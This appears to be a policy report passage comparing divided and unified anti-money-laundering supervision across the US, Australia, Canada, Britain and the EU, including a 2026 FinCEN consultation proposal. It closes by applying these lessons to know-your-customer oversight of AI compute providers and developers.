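Commonwealth Bank failed to report more than 53,000 large cash deposits on time between 2012 and 2015. Customers had made the deposits, worth about A$625 million, at machines that the bank's reporting system did not fully cover. In 2018 the bank agreed to pay a A$700 million penalty. That year, an inquiry by Australia's banking regulator blamed wider failings at the bank partly on complacency caused by its financial success.

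Westpac failed to report more than 19.5 million international transfers, worth over A$11 billion, between 2013 and 2018. AUSTRAC learned of the missing reports when the bank disclosed them, and Westpac paid a A$1.3 billion penalty in 2020. In both cases, a single supervisor imposed a heavy penalty but took years to discover that reports were missing from its own database.

Having a single supervisor did not guarantee full coverage in Australia either. Its main AML law left out lawyers, accountants and real estate agents, and Parliament did not vote to include them until 2024, with effect from July 2026.

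FINTRAC is Canada's equivalent of AUSTRAC. It shared the review of banks' AML controls with the federal banking regulator until 2021, when it became solely responsible. In May 2024, five months before the U.S. penalties, FINTRAC fined TD C$9.2 million over its Canadian business. The fine was FINTRAC's largest up to then, but Canadian law capped the penalty for each very serious violation at C$500,000. Because of that cap, we can't tell which country supervised TD better by comparing the penalties. The cap also shows that a single supervisor can be weak if the legislature gives it weak powers.

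The Cullen Commission, a public inquiry into money laundering in British Columbia, concluded in 2022 that Canada's federal anti-money-laundering system was not effective. FINTRAC, the central agency, had received more than 31 million reports in 2019–20 but sent law enforcement only 2,057 packages of intelligence. The commission responded to this weakness by recommending an additional body, an anti-money-laundering commissioner appointed by the province.

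These cases count against the claim that unifying supervision would by itself have prevented failures like those at HSBC and TD. They do not prove that single supervisors perform worse, because a regulator that looks harder finds more violations, and nobody knows how much laundering each country missed.

### Britain's professional bodies

Britain provides better evidence for the critics of division. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises banks, but 22 professional bodies have supervised lawyers and accountants. In 2018 a new unit inside the FCA reviewed these bodies and found that nearly a quarter did no AML supervision. In October 2025 the government decided to transfer their AML work to the FCA. Veronica Stratford-Tuke's *Unfinished Business*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, reports that the reform was moving into legislation by September 2026 and argues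 that the real test is making the new system work.

Britain's supervisors had other problems besides their number. Many were professional bodies that also represent the members they supervise and depend on their fees, which gave them a reason to be lenient. Making supervisors independent of the professions would remove that conflict even if Britain kept several of them. Many of the bodies were also small, and some may not have been able to afford specialist staff.

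The FCA's record with banks is another reason for caution about blaming divided supervision. The FCA prosecuted NatWest, which pleaded guilty in 2021 to failing to monitor a customer properly. The customer, a jewelry business, had deposited about £365 million over roughly five years, much of it in cash. Although the FCA had sole responsibility, it did not stop the deposits.

### Danske Bank and the European Union's new authority

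About €200 billion from customers outside Estonia passed through the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank between 2007 and 2015, and much of it was suspicious. Denmark and Estonia each had a single financial supervisor. The Estonian supervisor was responsible for the branch's compliance with AML rules, and the Danish supervisor was responsible for how the bank as a whole was run. Each later argued that the other should have done more.

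The case therefore supports both sides. Neither country divided supervision at home, and this did not prevent the failures. But the bank had two supervisors with different responsibilities, which helps explain why neither took charge. The nearest U.S. equivalent is a financial group whose bank, brokerage and money transmitter share a faulty monitoring system but have different examiners.

The European Union responded by creating the Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which began work in Frankfurt in 2025. From 2028 it will directly supervise about 40 high-risk financial groups and firms that operate across borders, while national supervisors will continue to examine most other businesses.

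### The Financial Action Task Force's evaluations

FATF compares countries using common criteria, although its assessors judge how well a system works and do not measure laundering directly. Its *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) rated the effectiveness of U.S. supervision as moderate, the third-highest of four grades. The assessors considered supervision of banks and securities firms robust on the whole. They thought the most significant gap was the lack of comprehensive supervision of nonfinancial businesses other than casinos.

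The next evaluation, FATF (2026), followed a visit in March 2026 and came out on December 1. It rates US effectiveness as high or substantial on nine of 11 outcomes, according to *FATF US evaluation 2026*, a blogger's account of the report (Pycraft, 2026). The evaluation lists supervision of the core financial sector as a strength. The two low ratings are for transparency about company ownership and for supervision of nonfinancial businesses. Lawyers, accountants, real estate agents and firms that set up companies and trusts still have no comprehensive AML duties. FATF placed the country in enhanced follow-up, the more intensive of its two monitoring tracks, and gave it three years to complete a list of actions.

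The supervision ratings from 2016 and 2026 are not directly comparable. In 2016 one rating covered supervision of every sector, but FATF now rates supervision of financial and nonfinancial businesses separately. Financial supervision may look better in 2026 partly because the supervision of lawyers and real estate agents no longer lowers its rating.

Even so, FATF's findings fit poorly with the argument against division. FATF praised the part of the system where several federal regulators share the work, and gave its low supervision rating to a sector where many businesses have no comprehensive duties for a supervisor to check. In *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, Appel (2026) interprets the same report more harshly, but weak rules, like missing duties, are a different problem from having too many examiners.

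### New York and Standard Chartered

Overlapping supervision lets a second agency act when the first does not, an advantage that the critics' argument leaves out. On August 6, 2012, New York's Department of Financial Services accused the British bank Standard Chartered of hiding about $250 billion in transactions for Iranian clients and threatened to revoke its license to operate in the state. Eight days later the bank agreed to pay New York $340 million. Federal agencies and the Manhattan district attorney, who had been investigating longer, settled in December for $327 million.

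The case mainly concerned sanctions evasion. The bank had approached authorities about the transactions in 2010, and New York did not discover anything the federal agencies had missed. But New York was willing to act publicly before the others were ready, and no federal agency could stop it from threatening the bank's license.

Early action also had drawbacks. It disrupted negotiations over a joint settlement, and Standard Chartered had to answer several authorities about the same conduct. New York kept the money from its own settlement, which gives a state a reason to move first even when that doesn't serve the public. The first penalty did not fix the bank's controls, and New York fined it another $300 million in 2014 because its transaction monitoring was still failing.

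HSBC is a less visible example of the same benefit. The OCC took strong action after learning that law enforcement agencies were investigating the bank. If no other agency had been able to investigate, the OCC's senior officials would have had less reason to change course.

### When a second examiner helps

*Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) made the general case for overlap in government, which reformers tended to see as waste. Its author, the political scientist Martin Landau, borrowed from engineering the idea that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts if one part can take over when another fails. If each of n agencies misses a problem with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they all miss it is pⁿ. With p at 30 percent, two agencies would both miss 9 percent of problems, and three would all miss 2.7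 percent. The chance of failure therefore falls much faster than costs rise, since costs grow only in proportion to the number of agencies.

The calculation depends heavily on the examiners' errors being independent. Suppose that 20 percent of problems are undetectable to any examiner, perhaps because the bank hides them or the shared examination manual overlooks them. If each examiner still misses 30 percent of problems overall, two examiners would both miss about 21 percent. The second examiner would help much less than Landau's formula suggests.

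The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004), writing about security at nuclear facilities, described this problem of shared causes and two others. People may work less carefully when they expect a colleague to catch their mistakes, and an organization may take more risks because it trusts its backups. If two examiners each relaxed enough to miss 55 percent of problems, about 30 percent would get past both, which is no better than one careful examiner.

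Federal and state regulators are more likely to be independent of each other when deciding whether to act than when detecting problems. Their bank examiners use the same manual and often read the same files, so they are likely to share blind spots. But New York's officials, unlike the OCC's leaders, answered to a governor. Overlapping supervision therefore probably protects better against a regulator that knows of a problem and delays than against a problem that is hard to see. The HSBC failure was mostly this kind of delay.

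Agencies with overlapping duties can give a business conflicting instructions if they don't coordinate. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi note that Congress often gives several agencies overlapping or closely related duties. They argue that coordination can often reduce the resulting problems without merging the agencies, through tools such as consultation, written agreements and joint policymaking.

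Money-laundering supervision already uses several of these tools, including the bank regulators' joint manual and their 2004 agreement with FinCEN. Yet the OCC, which signed that agreement, did not issue its order against HSBC until 2010. A duty to share findings helps little if officials are reluctant to treat a problem as serious enough to report. An agency that can conduct its own examinations depends less on their judgment.

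### The failures that division explains

Divided supervision best explains the failures where one agency needed something from another, such as the IRS's dependence on FinCEN for penalties and FINRA's long wait for direct access to SARs. It also explains the missing program rule for banks without a federal regulator and the bank regulators' inconsistent labels for similar problems. Even these problems need not be fixed by merging agencies. The Treasury could let the IRS impose modest fines, and FinCEN closed the gap in the program rule without changing who examined the banks.

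Divided supervision does little to explain the long intervals between IRS examinations, which have more to do with staffing. It also does not explain why investment advisers, lawyers and real estate agents lack comprehensive anti-money-laundering duties, since Congress and the Treasury decide whom the rules cover. It explains little about the failures at HSBC or TD, where a regulator with full powers either did not use them for years or did not recognize how serious the problem was. Those two banks account for much more documented laundering than any case that investigators have traced to a gap between agencies.

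## The 2026 proposal to have bank regulators consult FinCEN before acting

On April 10, 2026, FinCEN proposed that bank regulators consult it before taking serious action over a bank's anti-money-laundering program. The OCC, FDIC and NCUA proposed matching changes to their own rules the same day. The Federal Reserve published its version in July without the consultation requirement. All were still proposals in late October 2026, when Morrison Foerster summarized them. FinCEN plans to give businesses 12 months to prepare once it issues a final rule.

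### What the Treasury wanted to change

In June 2025 the Treasury published its principles for reforming the Bank Secrecy Act. It wanted financial institutions to comply with the law, put more resources into higher risks than lower ones, and give law enforcement highly useful information. It also wanted examiners to judge whether a program was reasonably designed for the institution's risks. In October 2025 Secretary Bessent complained that supervision had too often involved a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation".

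FinCEN had proposed rewriting the program rules in July 2024, and all four bank regulators followed with a joint proposal that August. Commenters on FinCEN's version worried that examiners would penalize a bank for moving staff from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. FinCEN has abandoned that version. In the new proposal, FinCEN argues that banks know their customers and risks better than regulators do. The proposal would limit when a regulator can act on an examiner's criticism.

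### When a regulator could act

The proposed section, 31 CFR 1020.221, relies on a distinction between establishing a program and implementing it. A bank establishes a program by putting the four required parts in place, with controls designed for its risks and a compliance officer based in the United States. It implements the program by carrying it out "in all material respects".

If a bank has not properly established a program, FinCEN and the regulators could act as they do now. If it has, they would need to find a "significant or systemic" failure to implement the program before acting. This limit would apply to FinCEN's enforcement actions over the program requirement, and to significant supervisory actions by FinCEN or by a regulator using delegated power. It would not protect a bank that failed to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), which is a separate requirement, or affect criminal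 prosecution.

The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. FinCEN gives the example of a bank whose own testing shows that a new type of customer is high risk. If the bank keeps treating those customers as low risk, its controls are no longer reasonably designed, so it has failed to establish a program and loses the protection. Examiners who once disagreed over whether a problem was a violation or a deficiency could now disagree over whether it was a failure of design or of implementation. FinCEN asked commenters whether it should clarify both terms.

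The proposal defines a "significant AML/CFT supervisory action" as a written communication or other formal determination that does all of the following:

- identifies an alleged deficiency, weakness, violation, or unsafe or unsound practice relating to a BSA requirement
- tells the bank what the regulator expects it to do about the problem
- contemplates significant or programmatic measures by the bank.

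The definition would cover a letter telling a bank to replace its transaction monitoring system, but not an examiner's suggestion that the bank tidy its training records, because it excludes observations, suggestions and other informal comments. FinCEN asked whether "any written communication" was too broad.

The new threshold may change little for formal orders, because the bank regulators had already said in 2020 that isolated or technical problems generally do not lead to an enforcement action. It would have more effect on the private letters that regulators send earlier, when a problem may still be small.

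### The notice and FinCEN's reply

The proposal would require a bank regulator to give FinCEN written notice at least 30 days before taking a significant supervisory action. Under a 2004 agreement with FinCEN, bank regulators report a significant problem within 30 days after citing the bank in writing, so FinCEN often learns of the criticism after the bank does. Advance notice would let FinCEN comment while the regulator could still change its plans.

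The regulator would send FinCEN the relevant parts of its draft report or order, the examination workpapers that support it, and the relevant information it received from the bank. It would not have to send anything over which the bank could claim legal privilege. It would also have to answer FinCEN's further questions as far as reasonably practicable.

FinCEN's director could then offer a view, including on how effective the bank's program is. The regulator would have to consider that view but could reject it. The proposed text does not require the regulator to wait for a late reply or explain a disagreement. Even so, a regulator might hesitate to proceed over the objection of the agency that administers the act.

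A regulator could give less than 30 days' notice if it needed to act sooner against an unsafe or unsound practice. The regulator alone would decide whether a case was that urgent. This exception makes consultation less likely to delay urgent action, but a regulator that disliked consulting could also use it freely.

In forming a view, the director would consider how far the bank had advanced the government's priorities. The bank could earn credit by giving investigators highly useful information, analyzing data proactively or using artificial intelligence effectively. The director would also consider the bank's size and risks, and could consider any other factor the director thought appropriate.

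It makes sense to reward banks for being useful to investigators, since the BSA exists partly to give investigators evidence. But a bank can report one group of criminals well and miss another entirely, and investigators cannot easily judge the reports a bank never filed. The open-ended last factor also leaves room for the inconsistency that FinCEN wants to reduce.

FinCEN might struggle to review every notice in time. If the citation rate GAO reported for 2015 to 2018, about 23 percent of institutions a year, still held, the OCC, FDIC and NCUA would cite BSA violations at roughly 1,800 of the 7,920 institutions they now supervise. If one in four of those citations led to a significant supervisory action, FinCEN would receive about nine notices a week. It has taken months to handle referrals in the past, and it would lose much of its influence if a backlog built up, because regulators could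 act after 30 days without its view.

FinCEN expects the whole rule, including consultation, to cost it about $6.2 million in the first year and $7.5 million in an average later year. The higher figure is about 4 percent of its 2025 budget. FinCEN assumes in its estimate that it will get extra money for the work. The estimate excludes the bank regulators' consultation costs, which FinCEN expects to be modest, although it acknowledges that consultation would add layers of review.

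### Why the bank regulators' own rules matter

FinCEN's text would bind a bank regulator only when the regulator used delegated power. Because FinCEN has delegated only examination, the text would not require consultation before a regulator issued fines or cease-and-desist orders. If only FinCEN's rule required consultation, a regulator could also avoid it by basing a supervisory letter for the same finding on its own program rule, such as the FDIC's 12 CFR 326.8.

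FinCEN therefore expected the regulators to impose a similar requirement on themselves. In a public summary, FinCEN (2026) wrote that regulators would have to consult it before certain "supervisory or enforcement actions", which would be true only if the regulators adopted that requirement.

The OCC, FDIC and NCUA said in their joint proposal that they wanted to enhance FinCEN's role. The proposal would require consultation and widen information sharing, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). An FDIC letter reposted by Compliance Alliance (2026) mentions two options for changing how information reaches FinCEN. Riker Danzig's *The Federal Reserve Proposes New Anti-Money Laundering Rules for Banks* describes these provisions as covering information that banks share with FinCEN. The provisions could matter in a dispute, because a bank is not free to disclose examination findings and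 might otherwise be unable to give FinCEN its side.

A regulator could repeal its own consultation requirement through a new rulemaking, without FinCEN's consent. FinCEN would remove the clause in its program rule requiring banks to comply with their regulator's program rule, because it expects the two rules to match. If the rules later diverged, a bank would have to satisfy both. FinCEN asked commenters how to keep the rules working together.

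However, no agency can change section 1818(s), which requires an order when a bank fails to correct a previously reported problem with its program. If the problem is real but neither significant nor systemic, the proposed threshold would weigh against action, while the statute would appear to require an order. FinCEN's text does not resolve this conflict because it covers only delegated power.

### One finding at a state bank

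Suppose the FDIC and a state regulator jointly examine an insured state-chartered bank that has $2 billion in assets and is not a member of the Federal Reserve System. The bank bought a smaller bank eight months earlier, and the examiners discover that its monitoring system has never received the foreign wires from the acquired branches. The bank's written policy requires the system to screen all wires.

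The FDIC would first have to classify the fault. If the policy was sound but the bank's staff failed to connect the branches, the bank failed to implement its program, and the FDIC would have to decide whether the failure was significant or systemic. But if the bank never updated its risk assessment or controls after the purchase changed its risks, it may have failed to establish an adequate program, in which case the new threshold would not apply.

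Assume that the FDIC finds a significant failure to implement the program and plans a letter requiring the bank to rebuild its monitoring. The two supervisors could then proceed as follows:

| Stage | FDIC | State regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to act | Applies the new threshold | Applies state law, without the new threshold |
| April 1, draft letter ready | Sends FinCEN the draft and supporting papers | Can write to the bank at once |
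| During April | Answers FinCEN's questions | Can negotiate a consent order |
| May 1 | Considers any view from FinCEN, then sends, changes or drops the letter | Has no duty to consider FinCEN's view |

State law may require the bank to follow federal program rules, including the new definitions. But the proposed limit on when regulators can act applies only to FinCEN and the federal bank regulators, so a state could pursue a failure that the FDIC considered too minor to act on.

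The supporting papers could cause a second difficulty, because some of those from a joint examination may belong partly to the state, and FinCEN needs the state's approval to see them. If the state had not approved in advance, the FDIC might be unable to send a complete file on April 1.

The state would then have to wait a month for the FDIC, letting a federal procedure delay a state decision, or act alone. If it acted alone, the bank could receive one set of instructions in April and another in May, even though the joint examination was meant to prevent this.

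The result could differ too. FinCEN might tell the FDIC that the bank's reports on other customers had helped several investigations and that its program was effective overall. The FDIC could still send the letter. If it dropped the letter, the state could issue an order over a program that both federal agencies had decided to leave alone.

If the wire transfers suggested that criminals were using the branches at that moment, the FDIC could shorten the notice to a few days, and the two supervisors could act at almost the same time.

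### The Federal Reserve's separate proposal

The Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 on July 7, 2026, to propose its own program rule, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The Federal Reserve (2026) said it intended the changes to align with those of the other four agencies. Like them, it would concentrate on significant failures once a bank had established a program. But the board left out the consultation requirement and asked the public whether to add one. Davis Polk noted that the board did not explain the omission. Comments were due by September 8, according to the rule's docket.

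FinCEN had apparently expected the Federal Reserve to take part. It consulted the Federal Reserve when preparing the April proposal, which lists the Federal Reserve among the regulators that must consult FinCEN when using delegated power. The proposal also refers to the Federal Reserve's own program rules in a passage about actions that regulators submit for review. If both proposals became final unchanged, the Federal Reserve would have to consult FinCEN when taking supervisory action under delegated power, but could avoid doing so by acting under its own power.

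WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Follows (To a Degree) FinCEN and Other Banking Agencies* (2026) calls the omission a significant departure from the Treasury's goal of uniform regulation. The law firm also says it is unclear whether the Federal Reserve and FinCEN would continue to consult informally.

The Federal Reserve supervises 703 of the 8,623 banks and credit unions in FinCEN's count, or about 8 percent. Its proposal would cover 858 institutions, according to Orrick's *Fed proposes risk-based BSA/AML program requirements for supervised banks* (2026). These include many U.S. offices of foreign banks and corporations set up for international banking. The gap would therefore involve a small share of institutions, but some of them specialize in moving money across borders.

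It would also undermine the case for consistency. If two similar state banks had the same monitoring fault, FinCEN would be guaranteed to review the regulator's planned response only for the bank outside the Federal Reserve System.

### Support and criticism

The Treasury and FinCEN argue that consultation would make supervision more consistent. GAO had earlier found that the bank regulators used different labels for what looked like the same problem, which gives the argument some support. If FinCEN saw draft findings from several regulators, it could notice such differences before the findings reached banks. However, FinCEN has not estimated how common these differences are today, and the joint examination manual and the 2020 enforcement statement may have reduced them.

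Bank trade groups supported the proposal and asked for safeguards. The threshold would directly benefit banks, which FinCEN expects to face fewer supervisory and enforcement actions over minor faults.

CSBS, which represents state supervisors, was more doubtful. It warned that consultation could cause delays and divergence between state and federal supervisors, and preferred to make it optional. The joint examination above shows why the concern is reasonable. FinCEN had asked about one optional version, in which a bank could request consultation. That would reduce the number of notices, but banks would mostly ask when they thought a regulator was being too harsh. FinCEN would seldom see cases where a regulator was too lenient, so this version would be a poor way to achieve consistency.

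FinCEN also asked whether to require consultation only for banks with at least $10 billion in assets. The $2 billion bank in the example would then be exempt, and its two supervisors could act together without waiting for FinCEN. But FinCEN would not see in advance how regulators planned to treat smaller banks.

FinCEN had invited comment on extending the framework beyond banks, and the cryptocurrency industry wanted it to do so. Exchanges have a fair argument for equal treatment, because FinCEN would apply the same distinction between establishing and implementing a program to every covered industry but give only banks the protection that goes with it. An exchange with a well-designed program could still face a FinCEN penalty for an isolated failure. Consultation is less relevant to exchanges, because the IRS already relies on FinCEN to penalize them.

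Critics fear weaker enforcement. Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, voted against its version of the proposal. In *Statement on the Proposal for Bank Anti-money Laundering Programs*, Barr (2026) objected that the "significant or systemic" standard was new and undefined, and he was concerned that it might have unknown effects on the Federal Reserve's ability to show whether a bank was complying. Riker Danzig suggests that the missing consultation requirement may be connected to his dissent. That seems doubtful, because six members voted for the version without the requirement, and it kept the standard he objected to.

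His objection to the standard is stronger. The proposal doesn't define "systemic," and neither does the 2004 agreement between FinCEN and the bank regulators, which also uses the word. A regulator that reads it narrowly reports less to FinCEN under that agreement, and the proposal would also prevent the regulator from making a significant supervisory response to some faults. An examiner might then have to wait for a small failure in monitoring to grow before the regulator could require major repairs.

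FinCEN replies that a "paper program" would not protect a bank, because examiners would still check whether the bank carried out the program and allocated resources as it said it would. FinCEN also expects regulators to use the time saved on minor faults to pursue serious ones. This is plausible, but regulators could instead spend less on supervision. FinCEN said it lacked the data to estimate how much laundering the rule would prevent, so neither side has strong evidence about the effect on crime.

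### What the proposal would leave unchanged

The consultation requirement addresses a small part of the problems in BSA supervision. It could help the OCC, FDIC and NCUA respond more consistently to similar program failures, and it would give FinCEN earlier and fuller information about cases where those agencies plan to act.

The proposal would do much less about a regulator that fails to act, because regulators would have to notify FinCEN only of actions they intended to take. If senior officials rejected their examiners' recommendation, as in the HSBC case, FinCEN would receive no notice. Requiring regulators to report serious findings they had decided not to pursue would address this problem more directly.

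The proposal would also leave the IRS's examinations and referrals unchanged. Among the institutions the IRS examines, the new threshold would affect only banks without a federal regulator. FinCEN would have to meet that threshold before penalizing such a bank over its program, but the IRS would not have to consult FinCEN before sending the bank a letter, because the consultation requirement names only the four bank regulators.

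The SEC, the CFTC and the SROs would continue to examine brokers, funds and futures firms without consulting FinCEN first. If a bank and its sister brokerage shared a faulty monitoring system, FinCEN could get advance notice of the OCC's planned letter to the bank but none from the SEC about the brokerage. States would keep their powers over banks and money transmitters.

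## Dividing oversight of computing power among agencies

The know-your-customer (KYC) duty, which requires banks to establish who their customers are, has become a model for proposals to supervise artificial intelligence. Developers train the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of specialized chips, which many rent from cloud companies. Several researchers want cloud companies to identify their largest customers and report some of those customers' activities, much as banks do under the BSA. If Congress adopted such a duty, some agency would have to check that the companies complied.

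### Why computing power is a point of control

Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, estimate that the computing power used for training has grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010. Most developers cannot afford data centers large enough for this work, so a government can find many of the largest projects by watching a small number of providers.

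A provider can estimate the size of a project without reading the customer's data or code, because it already records chips and hours for billing:

operations ≈ chips × peak operations per second × seconds × share of peak speed achieved

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the threshold for reporting a training run at 10²⁶ operations. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a run that size would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at about a third of their peak speed. A customer's total computing use is only an upper limit on any single run, since developers also use rented chips for experiments. Egan and Heim thought the total might be two to four times what the final run needed.

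Rented computing power is also easier to control than exported chips, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while the government cannot recall a chip once it has left the country.

However, the amount of computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger. Egan and Heim acknowledged that some models trained with little computing power already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons. They also expected any threshold to need regular review as training became more efficient. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. A provider that reported only training runs above that threshold would have missed these models.

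### Duties on chip sellers and compute providers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which advanced chips need an export license. For years its rules covered shipping a chip but not renting out the chip's computing power. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to a BIS opinion of January 2009, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore use chips that it could not have imported, as long as they were in a third country.

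BIS narrowed this gap on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed adjusted for the precision of the calculations.

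The export rule's threshold is roughly 760 H100 chips. At the speed Heim and colleagues assumed, that many chips would need almost 20 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule reaches much smaller customers than the 2023 order did. BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share work and data as a single system. Data centers that already served companies covered by the rule have 90 days to obtain a license.

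The rule gives data-center operators a strong reason to find out who owns their customers, but it is not a general KYC duty. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed something closer to one. Its *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require U.S. cloud infrastructure companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large AI models. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence* notes that the duties would extend to foreign companies that resell U.S. cloud services. Domestic customers would be exempt.

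The proposal does not appear to have become law. AGORA, a database of AI policy, listed it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. The proposal relied on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one of them, Biden's AI order, in January 2025. The other, from January 2021, rests on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, which the president renewed in March 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026). BIS could probably still finalize the identity checks, but it would have a weaker legal basis for the reports on AI training.

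Commenters disagreed about whether the proposal would work. ITIF, a technology think tank, supported the goal but argued that the measures would be ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024). The i2Coalition, an industry group, wanted providers to be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models (*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*, 2024). That would make compliance cheaper, but the customers with the most to hide would be the most willing to sign a false certification. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considered the identity checks an important step but urged BIS to delay the monitoring of AI models until allies adopted complementary rules.

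### Duties on AI developers

States have moved faster than Congress to regulate the companies that build AI models. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and gives them 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). An Illinois law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer could soon have to report the same incident to two states on different deadlines.

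Federal testing of AI models is formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for more than two weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. Commerce can therefore use its export powers against developers as well as chip sellers.

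Three proposals in Congress would put a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies. None had become law by early December 2026.

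### Who has compared compute providers with banks

Egan and Heim published a detailed scheme for know-your-customer checks on AI computing power in October 2023, after Microsoft and some researchers had suggested such checks. They wrote that banks largely ignored the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. They concluded that a compute regulator should be willing to impose substantial penalties. They also expected compute customers to copy "structuring", or splitting a transaction to stay under a reporting threshold.

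Egan and Heim simplified how banking supervision works. They named FinCEN as the enforcer of the BSA and left out the agencies that conduct nearly all the examinations. For compute, they recommended one new unit in the Commerce Department to design, administer and enforce the scheme. The unit would draw on the expertise of BIS, FinCEN and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and consult the Defense and State Departments.

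Heim and colleagues expanded the idea in 2024. They proposed that providers secure AI systems, keep records of large customers, verify some of what those customers report, and cut off customers who break the rules. Providers would also need supervision, including spot checks and possibly licenses. Heim and colleagues recommended a "centralized authority" in Commerce to deal with both providers and developers. They wanted the department to weigh industry opportunity and risk together, and to coordinate the work with BIS's controls on chips.

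Neither paper cites the record of divided anti-money-laundering supervision as a reason for choosing a single body. The lesson tested below is an inference from that record that neither paper makes.

### The argument from precedent

A supporter of a single compute regulator could argue that compute providers resemble banks, because both would have to identify customers and report some of their activity. The supporter could add that dividing supervision of banks and similar businesses among many agencies caused serious failures, and that compute oversight, which is also becoming divided, will fail in similar ways unless one agency takes charge.

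A provider of computing power can identify a customer and keep records about as well as a bank can, but it is less able to judge whether the customer's activity is suspicious. A bank sees who sends and receives money, while a provider that respects its customers' privacy sees mainly how many chips they use and how much data moves between those chips.

The description of banking supervision is accurate, except that the states examine under their own laws. This matters for overseeing computing power because a lead agency could withdraw authority it had delegated, but not authority that Congress or a state had given to another regulator.

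The claim that divided supervision caused the failures is only partly true. Division explains the failures that occurred when one agency handed work to another, but little of what went wrong at HSBC or TD Bank.

The rules on chips and data centers are less divided than the argument supposes, because BIS administers them alone. Oversight of developers is more clearly divided, with separate roles for three states and the federal government. Both kinds of oversight apply to companies such as Google, which build AI models and run their own data centers. California could examine such a company's safety framework while Commerce examined its use of chips, and each might learn something the other needed.

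Making one agency responsible can also hide disagreement within the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November export rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In March, Commerce withdrew a draft rule that would have required U.S. approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A former official told Freifeld (2026), a Reuters reporter, that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration.

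The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument, because BIS has left gaps of its own. It kept remote access outside its rules for nearly 18 years. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that, for 18 months, overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies may also have been able to buy advanced chips without a license. Officials disputed that this second gap ever existed, so it is weaker evidence.

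BIS's own handling of one rule was also enough to leave companies unsure for 18 months which rules applied. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that BIS had issued that January. A year later GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the announcement fell under the law that requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, and the law firm Pillsbury advised that the original rule remained legally in effect. BIS did not formally rescind most of the original rule until November 2026.

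### Design choices that answer the BSA's defects

The defects in BSA supervision suggest specific features for a compute scheme. Most would be useful even if Congress chose a single agency.

| Defect in BSA supervision | Design choice for compute | Would a single agency need it? |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS did not know all the businesses it had to examine | A register of providers and large chip clusters | Yes |
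| The IRS could find violations but not fine most of them | Examiners' own agency can impose penalties | Yes |
| FINRA and some states could not search the reports | One reporting channel open to all supervisors | Yes, so that its own offices share reports |
| Regulators gave similar problems different labels | A common manual with common labels | Yes, for consistency among its examiners |
| OCC officials delayed action against HSBC | A lead agency can examine and act for itself | It would need an outside check instead |

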